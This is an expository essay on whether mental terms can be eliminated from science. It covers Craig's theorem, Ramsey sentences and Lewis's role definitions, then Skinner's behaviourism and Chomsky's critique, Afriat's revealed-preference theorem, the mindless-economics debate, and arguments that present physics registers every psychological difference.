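Philosophers argued about this example for years. Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela supported some form of Hempel's thesis, while Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman opposed it. The dispute depends largely on what justifies the chemist's inference from the five properties to white phosphorus, and from there to the flame. Two rules would justify both steps: (1) evidence supports any hypothesis that implies it, and (2) evidence that supports a hypothesis also supports whatever the hypothesis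 implies. But together, these rules would let any evidence support any claim. For example, the hypothesis "this lump smells of garlic and it will rain tomorrow" implies that the lump smells of garlic. By the first rule, the smell supports the hypothesis, and by the second, it supports the forecast of rain.

The chemist therefore needs some further reason to think that things with all five properties are usually white phosphorus. Hempel's seven sentences don't give one, because they could all be true even if most such things were something else. Suppose the chemist knows that most of them are white phosphorus. It follows that most things with the five properties burst into flame in air above 30°C. This statement contains no theoretical terms, so someone who wanted to avoid such terms could add it to Craig's replacement and make the prediction.

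Hempel's defenders can answer that scientists seldom have such a statistic in advance, and that guessing at a common underlying substance leads them to look for the statistic. That is a good reason to use theoretical terms in research, and Hempel also defended them for making theories simpler and suggesting new lines of inquiry. But it does not show that the terms are logically indispensable. The thesis may still be right for other kinds of inductive inference, but the phosphorus example does not establish it.

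*Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* (1985), a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, also rejects the inductive objection but criticizes Craig's method on other grounds. It examines ten theories of explanation and argues that, under each, a Craig replacement can fail to explain things that the original theory explains.

### The Ramsey sentence

Ramsey (1929), in *Theories*, described a simpler way to rewrite a theory, which keeps its form and replaces only the theoretical terms. Applied to the drinking theory, it gives a single statement. There are two properties, X and Y, such that:

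- anyone who has gone a day without drinking has X;
- anyone who has just seen water run from the tap has Y;
- anyone who has both X and Y goes to the tap.

If N stands for having gone a day without drinking, S for having just seen the water run and G for going to the tap, then in symbols this is:

∃X ∃Y ∀p [(Np → Xp) ∧ (Sp → Yp) ∧ ((Xp ∧ Yp) → Gp)]

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. It replaces "wants" and "believes" with variables, and the opening "there are" binds each variable wherever it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) states that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same observational consequences. This is because a logical proof does not depend on what "wants" means, so any proof that someone will go to the tap still works with X in place of "wants".

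The clauses have to stay together. Ramsey compared them to the sentences of a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story. To add that anyone who wants a drink looks at passing drinks vendors, a psychologist must put the new clause inside the original statement, after "there are two properties, X and Y", so that it concerns the same X. On its own, "there is a property such that anyone who has it looks at passing drinks vendors" is hardly worth stating, because the property could just be looking at them.

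Ramsey preferred this method to explicit definitions partly because it allows laws to be added in this way. He imagined someone who moves among three places and sees blue or red whenever their eyes are open. The theory contains no law about the colour of the third place when nobody is looking. A definition would have to specify that colour arbitrarily, for instance by counting the place as red unless someone sees that it is blue. If observers later discovered that the colour follows a cycle, they would have to change the definition, whereas a Ramsey sentence would need only an extra clause. A behavioural definition of "wants a drink" would similarly have to specify what people want while asleep, before psychologists had any theory about it.

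But the Ramsey sentence does not clearly remove anything except words. The drinking theory's Ramsey sentence still implies that people have properties that connect what has happened to them with what they do. Hempel concluded that the method avoids hypothetical entities "only in letter", and added that Ramsey had never claimed otherwise.

### Newman's objection

The Ramsey sentence also retains too little. Let X be the property of having gone a day without drinking, and let Y be the property of having just seen water run from the tap. The first two clauses are then trivially true, and the third is the direct law. So if the direct law is true, the Ramsey sentence is true, whether or not anyone has wants or beliefs. This reduces the three laws to the direct law, the one law a behaviourist would have kept.

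The mathematician Max Newman had raised the general problem in 1928, the year before Ramsey wrote *Theories*, against Bertrand Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the physical world. Benétreau-Dupin (2011) explains in *An Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* why structure alone is so uninformative. In standard logic, any set of things counts as a property, and any set of pairs counts as a relation. The claim that some relation arranges the five objects on a desk in order from first to last is therefore true of any five objects, because one can list them. Replacing every term in a theory with a variable would leave only a condition on how many things there are.

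Ramsey replaced only the theoretical terms, so a Ramsey sentence also keeps the theory's observational consequences. Newman objected that it has hardly any content beyond these consequences and how many things there are. Benétreau-Dupin does not regard this as a defeat, arguing that a theoretical term such as "mass" has empirical meaning because its values restrict what people can observe, and that an empiricist who wants to stay neutral about unobserved things needs nothing more. That defence does not help someone who thinks that people really want and believe things, because such a person means more by the drinking theory than that some pair of sets fits the behaviour.

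One remedy is to keep more words, such as "because". Suppose the first clause becomes "anyone who has gone a day without drinking has X because of it". Going a day without drinking does not cause itself, so X can no longer be the property of having done so. X must be an effect of the deprivation, and if the third clause also contains "because", X must also be a cause of going to the tap.

### Lewis's definition of mental states by their roles

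The philosopher David Lewis used Ramsey's device with a richer vocabulary of this kind. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) doubted that there is any special language for reporting observations. He kept the words that people understood before the theory was introduced, which may include "because" and "it is a law that". A Ramsey sentence with such words is much harder to satisfy. Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope that exactly one set of things would satisfy it, but he expected trouble for anyone who used only observational terms.

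If exactly one set fits the theory, Lewis takes the theoretical terms to name its members. In a causal version of the drinking theory, "wanting a drink" would name whatever state plays the part of X. If nothing comes close to playing that part, the term names nothing. Lewis's example is "phlogiston", the name for a substance chemists once thought burning things give off. If something nearly fits, the term can name that, so a theory with small mistakes may still be about real things. If several sets fit equally well, Lewis held that the terms name nothing, since any choice among them would be arbitrary.

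In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis applied this account to the mind. The paper opens with a detective in a country house, who reconstructs a crime by describing what three culprits, X, Y and Z, did. The listeners understand the story before they know who X is, and they identify X by finding the only person who did everything ascribed to X. Lewis treats folk psychology as a similar story about inner states. For Lewis, a mental state is whatever state has the right causal connections with what people sense, how they move and their other mental states. Wanting a drink, for instance, typically results from going without one, and combines with beliefs about taps to make people go to them.

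Lewis's account changes what reduction requires. On Nagel's account, scientists have to add bridge laws to connect mental terms with physical ones. On Lewis's, if neuroscientists discovered that a particular brain state plays the role of wanting a drink, it would follow from the meaning of the words that wanting a drink is that brain state, and scientists wouldn't need to add a bridge law.

Lewis accepted that defining a term shows how to do without it, but he preferred to call the method a "vindication" of theoretical terms because it also shows that there is no good reason to want to do without them. Similarly, the detective's listeners could stop using the letter X once they could name the culprit, but the culprit would still be guilty. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis describes himself as both a realist about the mind and a reductive materialist. Hempel had made a similar point about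 definitions in general, arguing that even if a theory's terms are only shorthand for observational phrases, they still refer to something if the theory is true.

The account has two difficulties. First, if wanting a drink is one brain state in people and another in octopuses, no single state plays the role in both, and under Lewis's 1970 rule the term would name nothing. Lewis later allowed a mental term to name different states in different kinds of creature. Second, nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, considers this the main puzzle about all such definitions. For example, some people who see water run from a tap might suspect a trick and not believe that there is water in it, which would refute the second law of the drinking theory. If that law is part of what "believes" means, the discovery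 casts doubt on whether beliefs exist, which an eliminativist might welcome. If the law is only a claim about believers, the theory was wrong about one thing that beliefs do.

### Electrons as well as beliefs

None of these methods depends on what the unwanted terms are about. Craig's theorem can be used to remove "electron" from physics as easily as "belief" from psychology, and both theories have Ramsey sentences. Anyone who inferred from the theorem that beliefs are unreal would have to draw the same conclusion about electrons.

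The same procedure can also remove physical terms and keep mental ones. Hempel noted that the theorem lets people draw the line between the two vocabularies wherever they like, and he was willing to keep "hungry" and "tired" because observers largely agree on when to apply them. Given a formal theory that connects hunger with the activity of neurons, a logician could remove "neuron" and keep "hungry" without losing any of the theory's consequences about hunger. A case against mental terms in particular therefore needs a premise from outside logic, such as Gyenis's claim that physics captures every observable difference that psychology does.

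## Has any science managed without mental terms?

The logical methods for removing mental terms start from a finished theory that contains them. Two groups of scientists instead tried to do without such terms in their research. Behaviourist psychologists looked for laws that connect an animal's behaviour directly with its surroundings and past. Economists who study "revealed preference" tried to restate consumer theory as a claim about what people buy, with no assumptions about what goes on in their minds.

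### Skinner's psychology without inner states

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defines behaviourism as the view that mental states in scientific theories are only constructs for redescribing behaviour. It quotes the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who expected scientists to discard words such as "consciousness" and "ideas". Bloomfield complained that people forget a speaker is making noise, and wanted linguists to show "that the speaker has no 'ideas' and that the noise is sufficient". Gyenis makes no such claim in the argument from sound waves, which is compatible with speakers having ideas.

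B.F. Skinner thought inner states were useless for predicting or controlling behaviour, though he did not deny that they exist. According to Hempel, Skinner wanted psychologists to skip these intermediate states and link outside events directly to behaviour. Skinner added in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) that explanations by inner states are often empty. If being thirsty is just a tendency to drink, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" means only that he drinks because he tends to drink.

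This approach worked well for simple behaviour. Skinner put hungry rats in a box with a lever that released food, and recorded how often they pressed it. He found a law that doesn't mention what a rat wants or expects. Rats that had received food for only some of their presses kept pressing longer after the food stopped than rats that had received it for every press.

### Latent learning

Many behaviourists thought that animals learn because rewards strengthen whatever they did just before. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment that made this hard to believe. They let hungry rats run once a day through a maze with fourteen junctions, and counted how often each rat took a wrong turning. There were three groups:

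- Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer errors.
- Rats that never found food improved only slightly.
- Rats that found no food for ten days, and then found it from day eleven onwards, improved only slightly at first. On day twelve their errors fell abruptly, to about the level of the rats that had found food from the start.

A single meal could hardly have taught a rat the right turning at fourteen junctions. The rats must have learned much of the layout during the ten days without food, although their behaviour had barely shown it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Tolman later described what such rats acquire as a "cognitive map". Some behaviourists replied that being taken out of the maze at the end each day was itself a reward. That might explain why the rats that never found food improved slightly, but not why so much learning stayed hidden until day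 eleven.

The experiment is evidence against a theory of how rewards work, but it does not refute Skinner's argument for skipping the middle link. A behaviourist can still state a direct law: a hungry rat that has explored a maze for ten days, and has just found food at the end, will make few errors on its next run. This law mentions only the rat's past and its behaviour, but it covers just one kind of test. If the experimenter blocked a corridor or moved the food, the behaviourist would need further laws, whereas a psychologist who supposes that the rat knows the layout can predict what it will do in each case. Supposing this also gives the psychologist a reason to try those tests. Hempel defended theoretical terms on similar grounds, and his defence has some force here.

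### Chomsky's review

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to extend the laboratory vocabulary to human speech. He called a remark a "response" to a "stimulus", and said that people make such remarks because listeners have "reinforced" them, for instance by paying attention. Noam Chomsky argued in a 1959 review that these words have a clear meaning in experiments with the lever box but lose it when a psychologist applies them to conversation.

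One of Chomsky's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that the remark is a response to some subtle property of the painting. But the person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, was hanging too low, or was one they had never seen before. Skinner would have to name a different property as the stimulus for each remark, and could do so only after hearing it, so a law connecting stimuli with responses would predict nothing. Chomsky made a similar complaint about reinforcement. Skinner allowed that people can find it reinforcing to talk to themselves, or to imagine how a future reader will react, and Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X likes or wants Y. If Chomsky was right, Skinner was still using mental terms under other names.

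Chomsky also argued that children could not learn a language as they do if they merely responded to stimuli. As Dietrich and List point out, a child who learned grammar by random trial and error should make every kind of mistake that the words allow, but children hardly ever make some of them. Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist who supported Skinner, replied in 1970 that *Verbal Behavior* offered a hypothesis for experimenters to test, and that Chomsky had produced no data against it. But by then most psychologists and linguists had gone back to explaining behaviour by inner states and processes.

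### A shopper and Afriat's theorem

Economists kept the behaviourist approach for longer, and in one area it succeeded. They often explain purchases with a utility function, which assigns a number to every bundle of goods. The shopper buys the affordable bundle with the highest number. Nobody can see the numbers, which raises the question of what the theory implies about purchases alone.

Suppose a shop sells apples and pears, and their prices change from one week to the next. Two bundles then cost:

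| Prices | Two apples and one pear | One apple and two pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples $2, pears $1 | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2: apples $1, pears $2 | $4 | $5 |

A shopper buys two apples and one pear in week 1, and one apple and two pears in week 2. Each time her bundle costs $5 and the other would have cost $4. If she prefers more fruit to less, the first purchase shows that she strictly prefers the apple-heavy bundle, because she could have bought the pear-heavy one and spent the remaining dollar on extra fruit. The second purchase likewise shows that she strictly prefers the pear-heavy bundle. No utility function on which more is better can fit both purchases, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

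If she instead buys the pear-heavy bundle in week 1 and the apple-heavy one in week 2, the conflict disappears. She spends $4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $5, so neither purchase shows that she prefers one bundle to the other. Both purchases fit a utility function equal to the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. With $4 to spend in week 1, a shopper who buys *a* apples can afford 4 − 2*a* pears. The product *a*(4 − 2*a*) is highest when *a* = 1, which leaves money for two pears. The calculation for week 2 is the same with the fruits exchanged.

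The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that conflicts of this kind are the only evidence that could count against the theory. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem for any finite record of purchases and prices. A purchase reveals that the shopper likes the bundle at least as much as any bundle that cost no more at the time, and strictly more than any that cost less. The record satisfies the "generalized axiom of revealed preference", or GARP, if these comparisons never form a circle that includes a strict one. According to Afriat's theorem, the following statements are equivalent:

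1. The purchases fit some preference ordering on which every bundle has a slightly different one that the shopper would like better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u₁, u₂, … and positive numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous, gives a higher number to any bundle with more in it, and is concave, which roughly means that extra goods never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of them.

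The inequalities in the third statement give a practical test, because a computer can check quickly whether suitable numbers exist. For the shopper's original purchases, the difference in cost is 4 − 5 = −1 both times, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Since both λs are positive, u₂ would have to be smaller than u₁ and u₁ smaller than u₂, which is impossible. After the swap, the difference is +1 both times, and u₁ = u₂ = 0 with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities.

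GARP mentions only purchases and prices, yet it captures everything the utility theory implies about such a record. In this case, a science removed its mental terms without losing observable content. Unlike the infinite list of axioms that Craig's method produces, GARP can be stated in a sentence. But it covers only purchases at known prices, and it depends on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues note that without some such assumption every record fits the theory, since a shopper who liked all bundles equally might buy anything.

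### Empirical content as a list of forbidden patterns

Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, generalize this way of finding out what a theory implies about observations. They treat a theory as the set of all the ways the world might be if the theory were true. A finite set of data falsifies the theory if none of those ways contains the data. The theory's empirical content is the weaker theory we get by adding every other way the world might be in which no finite set of data would falsify the original. In the published version (2014), they describe this weaker theory as the "least restrictive observationally equivalent theory".

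Their main theorem is that axioms of one particular form always capture this content. Each axiom says that a certain finite combination of observations never occurs:

∀x₁ … ∀xₙ ¬(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₘ)

Each A stands for something that an observer could record directly. The proof works by turning each finite set of data that the theory excludes into an axiom that excludes it. Together, these axioms make up the theory's empirical content. For example, the theory that people have consistent rankings of their options excludes someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee and coffee at least as much as cocoa, but does not like tea at least as much as cocoa. "There is a black swan" excludes no finite set of data, because however many white swans someone has seen, the next one might be black.

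The theorem explains why economists lose nothing observable if they replace utilities with preferences. Preference maximization requires only that people can rank their options consistently, while utility maximization also requires numbers that match the ranking. If someone has ranked finitely many options, economists can always supply the numbers by counting up from the bottom. The two theories differ only when there are infinitely many options.

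A patient might rank treatments by how much pain they relieve, and consider price only to break ties. If relief and price can both vary continuously, this ranking is consistent, but no utility function represents it. Such a function would have to give the cheapest treatment at each level of relief a higher number than the most expensive one, so each level would take up its own interval on the number line, and no two intervals would overlap. Each interval would contain at least one fraction. But there are more levels of relief than fractions, because the fractions can be put in a single endless list and the levels cannot. Any finite record of the patient's choices still fits some utility function, so no experiment could show that utility maximization is false of this patient while preference maximization is true.

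This result depends on what counts as data. Suppose an observer can record that someone likes one option at least as much as another, but can never record that they don't. Then even preference maximization has no empirical content, because a person who is indifferent between all the options would fit every possible record. If the observer can also record the absence of such a preference, the theory rules out inconsistent rankings such as the tea drinker's. Chambers and colleagues stress that failing to observe a preference is different from observing that there is none.

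The shopper's case depends on the data in the same way. In *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) compare Afriat's theorem with an earlier one by Marcel Richter. Afriat assumes that economists see only the shopper's chosen bundle at each set of prices, while Richter assumes that they know every bundle she would have been willing to choose. Till receipts don't show which other bundles she would have accepted. If economists knew that she would have accepted only the one she bought each week, her original purchases would conflict even without the assumption that more is better.

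A hypothesis that has no empirical content alone can still add content to another. Suppose a hospital's test can show that a patient has a certain virus but can never show that a patient is free of it. Then the hypothesis that everyone on the ward has the virus cannot be refuted. The hypothesis that nobody with the virus has a rash can be refuted only by a patient with both a positive test and a rash. Together, the two imply that nobody on the ward has a rash, which one untested patient with a rash would refute. So psychologists should not discard a hypothesis about beliefs merely because it has no testable consequences of its own.

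Theories about hidden preferences are hard to test because, like Ramsey sentences, they claim only that something suitable exists. An economist who tries a thousand preference orderings and finds none that fits has not refuted the theory, since infinitely many remain. In *General revealed preference theory*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) identify a large class of theories that avoid this problem. If the hidden relations were observable, each of these theories could be stated entirely in "for all" axioms that a machine could list. Any such theory also has a list of "for all" axioms about observable things alone, and whenever those axioms hold, suitable hidden relations exist. The theory's Ramsey sentence therefore adds nothing to the axioms about observable things.

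Preference maximization belongs to this class, but not every theory does. One exception is the claim that each man in an infinite population is matched with exactly one woman, when nobody can observe the matches. No axioms about who is a man and who is a woman can express this claim, because they cannot rule out two infinite groups of different sizes.

The economists define content more narrowly than Gyenis does. Under their definition, the archive theory of complete recordings has no content because it excludes no data, but under Gyenis's definition the theory makes part of psychology dispensable.

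### Should economics ignore the mind?

Economists disagree about how far to take this approach. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (circulated from 2005, published in 2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that only evidence about choices can test an economic theory. The economist Noah Smith quotes their main argument in a 2015 post on his blog Noahpinion, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*. If a theory inspired by psychology makes new predictions about behaviour, economists can test it by observing choices. If it makes none, the change is "vacuous". Either way, once the theory's implications are known, the psychological evidence that suggested it is irrelevant. Like Hempel's dilemma, this argument assumes that only observable implications matter. Gul and Pesendorfer state this assumption openly, writing that in standard economics "the testable implications of a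 theory are its content".

Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's content with the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason why evidence in economics should always be limited to choices, since other sciences have often found ways to observe what they once could not. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because some of its content cannot be revealed by any general procedure for observing choices.

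Smith's objection is more practical and comes from finance. An asset's price depends on what investors expect it to pay and on how much they value money in different circumstances, including how they feel about risk. Economists can't tell from prices alone which of these has changed. If surveys of investors' expectations predicted later prices, economists could use them to tell which had changed, and traders could make money from them.

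Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that a prediction about prices is a prediction about behaviour, which observed trades can test. But then their argument applies only to the final test of a theory, so economists still have a reason to collect surveys. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, makes the related point that psychological evidence can bear on a hypothesis that is only about choices.

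Dietrich and List's best example of a difference that choices can hide comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. If the large apple is missing, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, or may have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. Both explanations can fit the choices, but Dietrich and List argue that they describe different thoughts and experiences, and may predict different answers if someone asks the guest for a reason. Those answers are behaviour too, as Bloomfield would have noticed. So the example shows that apple choices alone are too narrow a basis for a theory of the guest, but it doesn't show that behaviour as a whole is too narrow.

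Dietrich and List also argue that mental states are real. Scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories posit, unless they have reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions contain preferences and beliefs, or at least relations that play the same roles, so economists should accept that these exist, just as scientists accept that electrons do. This argument would be weaker if an equally good theory could do without such relations, and Clarke argues that the difference between theories with them and theories without them can be surprisingly small.

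### Clarke's reply

Clarke's example is Eve, who has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. One gamble gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. Swapping the songs gives a gamble with an expected utility of 85. The theory predicts that she will rank a guaranteed Aerosmith song first, then the gamble worth 95, then the one worth 85, and a guaranteed Beyoncé song last. The theory may also include the claim that she would have had a higher utility for Beyoncé if she had spent time with Beyoncé fans.

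Dietrich and List's approach is functionalist, meaning that, like Lewis's, it identifies mental states by their roles. On this approach, Eve's utilities are whatever states of her brain lead from her past and her options to her choices. Clarke argues that such a theory says little more than a table that lists what Eve would choose in each situation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the table is correct.
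2. Eve's situation can affect her choice only through her brain, so each situation puts her brain in some state that leads to the choice in the table.
3. Collect all the brain states that result from situations in which the theory gives Eve a utility of 100 for Aerosmith, and call being in any of them "having a utility of 100 for Aerosmith". Do the same for every other value in the theory.
4. Everything the theory says about how utilities connect situations with choices is now true.

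The theory adds only the claim that each collection of brain states is a value of a genuine variable. "Solid, liquid or gas" is a genuine variable, but many people would deny that "red solid or blue liquid, as opposed to blue solid or red liquid" is one. If any collection will do, the functionalist theory has no more content than the table. This resembles Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences, which also relies on properties made up to fit.

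Functionalists can avoid the collapse by setting stricter conditions. They might require that the states behind a utility all belong to one brain region, but their theory would then be false if utilities depended on the whole brain. Functionalists usually want to avoid such commitments. Clarke also considers a weaker condition, that a variable must be able to take other values. This implies that some intervention could give a consumer any ranking, even one that puts 100 apples first, then 2, 3, 0 and 1, and 99 last. Clarke finds that implausible. A functionalist could reasonably accept some of these risks, since scientific theories often make claims that may prove false. But the theory would then need evidence about the brain as well as about choices.

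Clarke only partly agrees with the behaviourists, because "choice" may itself be a mental term. Suppose Eve wanders into a café where Beyoncé is playing, without knowing that the café next door is playing Aerosmith. If a choice is just a bodily movement with a certain result, she has chosen Beyoncé, and the theory that she always chooses Aerosmith is false. If she chooses only when she knows what her action will bring about, her behaviour doesn't refute the theory, but the theory now refers to her knowledge. The shopper raises the same problem. If she misread the price labels in both weeks, her purchases violate GARP although her preferences may be consistent. An economist who discounts the purchases for that reason has taken her beliefs into account, much as Chomsky thought Skinner was taking people's wants into account when he talked of reinforcement.

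### Behaviour and physics

Skinner and the revealed-preference economists replaced mental terms with words for behaviour, which are not terms of physics either. A rat can press a lever with its paw or its nose, and a shopper can pay for an apple with coins or a card. In each case, the behavioural laws treat the two as the same act, although the movements are physically very different.

Physics also covers the brain, which both programmes tried to leave out. Two sleeping rats behave alike even if one has spent ten days in Tolman and Honzik's maze and the other has never seen it, so a behaviourist can distinguish them only by their pasts. If the ten days left a trace in the first rat's brain, a physicist with good enough instruments could distinguish the rats as they slept. A physicist could also distinguish two dinner guests who always take the same apples, one out of politeness and the other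 because of unusual tastes, if their brains differ.

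## Does present physics register every difference that psychology registers?

Gyenis's own answer is yes. Gyenis claims that today's physics makes all of today's special sciences empirically dispensable, including psychology and folk psychology. A short name for this claim is present dispensability. Gyenis calls it "currentist empirical structure physicalism" and argues for it from the way psychologists measure things:

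1. Psychology separates two regions only if some measurement that psychologists accept gives different results in them, or would do so if someone carried it out.
2. Every possible result is a physical event, such as a spoken answer, the press of a button or the reading on an instrument.
3. Different results are different physical events, and present-day physics can tell them apart.
4. So present-day physics separates every pair of regions that psychology separates.

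Gyenis offers this as a "short plausibility argument", not a proof. The argument fits the methods psychologists use. In the Stroop test, people have to name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They hesitate longer when the word "green" is printed in red than when word and ink agree, and a microphone and a clock record the delay. Psychologists who study babies time how long a baby looks at a screen, and a baby who turns away reflects light differently from one who keeps looking. Electrodes on the scalp measure voltages, which are already physical quantities.

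The claim could still be false. Suppose a telepath in another building could reliably tell which of two patients was in pain, although no instrument could find any physical difference between the patients or their rooms. If psychologists accepted the telepath as a measuring device, they could distinguish two rooms that physicists could not. Nobody has found such a telepath, so the second and third steps rest on experience of which methods work.

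Some psychological distinctions depend on events at other times and places. If a patient says she visited Rome last spring, a psychologist has to know where she was then to decide whether the memory is false. A physical description of only the room she is speaking in leaves this out, so the comparison has to cover a stretch of space and time that includes her whereabouts last spring. The physical difference is then easy to find, because her body was either in Rome or somewhere else.

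### Quine and the flicker of a thought

W.V.O. Quine made a similar-sounding claim in his 1978 review of Nelson Goodman's *Ways of Worldmaking* in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that no event occurs, "not the flutter of an eyelid, not the flicker of a thought", unless some microphysical states are redistributed. He didn't mean that physicists could say which states these were, and he thought it usually hopeless and pointless to try.

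Taken literally, Quine's sentence is weaker than present dispensability in one respect. It implies that every thought comes with some physical change, but not that different thoughts come with different changes. It would still be true if two people thought different things while their brains changed in exactly the same way.

Quine had another reason for the claim. He wrote that covering every event is the business of physics, so a physicist who suspected that some event escaped the theory would look for a way to supplement it. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* concludes that if immaterial souls existed and did things, physicists would have to recognize suitably immaterial states. On this reading, Quine's claim holds because physics may expand to include whatever happens, so it is no evidence that present physics is enough.

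Goodman (1979) replied by reversing Quine's sentence to say that there is not the smallest microphysical change without some perception or conception. He thought both versions were articles of faith about correlations that nobody had specified. The objection is fair to Quine's sentence but has less force against Gyenis, who does specify a correlation. Different answers come with different sound waves, which anyone can check with a microphone.

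### Questions that nobody asks

Philosophers who defend physicalism often start from the completeness of physics, the thesis that earlier physical events and physical laws alone fix the chances of every physical event. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* treats this thesis as the key premise of the causal argument for physicalism. If physical causes account for every movement of the body, and minds also cause some of them, then minds are presumably physical too.

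The argument from measurement does not require physics to be causally complete. Suppose that an immaterial soul makes a patient say "yes". Physics would then be incomplete, because physical causes alone would not have fixed the chance that her vocal cords moved as they did. But "yes" and "no" would still be physically different sounds. Present dispensability also allows for entities that affect the nervous system differently from other physical systems, which Gyenis counts as a merit.

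The argument is less secure where nobody takes a measurement. Suppose two patients sit silently in separate waiting rooms. If asked, one would say she was in pain and the other would say she was not. Psychology distinguishes the two cases because Gyenis's standard counts unasked questions too. Neither patient speaks, so there are no sound waves to compare, and any physical difference must lie in the patients themselves. If souls determined what the patients would say, and left no trace in the body until someone asked, the two bodies could be physically alike, and physics would not register the difference.

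Gyenis could reply that a physicist may also imagine a test, using a loudspeaker to ask the question and a microphone to record the answer. But the rooms would then differ only in what would have happened in the test, not in anything physical that did happen.

If physics is complete, this problem disappears. Two physically identical patients in physically identical rooms would have the same chance of saying "yes" to the nurse. They might still give different answers by luck, but then there was no difference between them before she asked. So Gyenis can do without completeness for answers that people give, but needs something close to it for answers that they would have given.

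### The evidence for completeness

David Papineau's essay *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) explains why so few philosophers accepted the completeness of physics before the twentieth century. Descartes believed that the total quantity of motion stays constant but did not count direction as part of it, so the mind could steer particles in the brain without breaking the law. Leibniz replaced this law with ones that also covered direction, which left no way for the mind to affect the body. Newton's physics again allowed for such influence, because it permitted many kinds of force and did not rule out special ones in living or thinking bodies.

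Two later developments changed opinion. The first came in the mid-nineteenth century, when physicists established the conservation of energy. In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter and found that they gave off as much energy as their food supplied, to within about one per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one per cent of a dog's heat output is vastly more than the energy it takes to make a neuron fire. Also, energy is conserved only in a system that nothing outside acts on, and someone who believes in souls will deny that the brain is such a system. And as Papineau points out, a special mental force could obey the conservation law by storing and returning energy as a spring does.

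The second development was physiology. If special forces act in the body, physiologists should eventually have found a process that ordinary chemistry and electricity could not explain. Instead they explained one process after another. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. From these flows they calculated that a signal should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the speed they measured was 21.2. Papineau thinks that by the 1950s evidence of this kind had made completeness very hard to deny. This evidence is inductive, since nobody has traced a spoken answer back through every neuron that contributed to it.

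In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know all the particles and forces that matter at everyday energies. The chemical reactions in a brain involve a few electronvolts per molecule, and colliders have tested the known particles and forces at more than ten billion times that energy.

Colliders would have produced large numbers of any unknown particle that pushed electrons around in the brain strongly enough to change what someone says. In quantum field theory, if electrons can bounce off a particle, collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can also create it, and the strength of the first process fixes the strength of the second. Other particles may well remain undiscovered, but only if they are too heavy or short-lived to play a part in the brain, or hardly interact with its atoms.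 Laboratory tests of gravity would have revealed an unknown long-range force. They have ruled out any new force as strong as gravity that reaches further than about a tenth of a millimetre, and gravity between two neurons is far too weak to affect either.

### Emergent forces and shielded experiments

Carroll assumes that electrons obey the same laws in a brain as in a collider. The philosopher C.D. Broad would not have accepted this. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), he argued that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other combinations. For example, he thought a chemist who knew everything about silver and chlorine separately would still have to observe silver chloride to learn how it behaves. This view is called emergentism, and Broad thought it was probably also true of living things and minds.

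Brian McLaughlin's *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992) describes the emergentists as committed to "configurational forces", which act only when particles form certain complex arrangements. McLaughlin finds nothing incoherent in this, and attributes emergentism's decline to scientific discoveries rather than philosophical refutation. In 1927, two years after C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms. Chemistry had been the emergentists' best example, but it no longer seemed to require configurational forces.

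Even if configurational forces act in brains, psychology would not be indispensable. The forces would depend on how the particles are arranged, so two silent patients with the same arrangement would be subject to the same forces and have the same chance of answering "yes". Physics would be incomplete without laws for these forces, but a counterexample requires a psychological difference without a physical one, which these forces would not produce.

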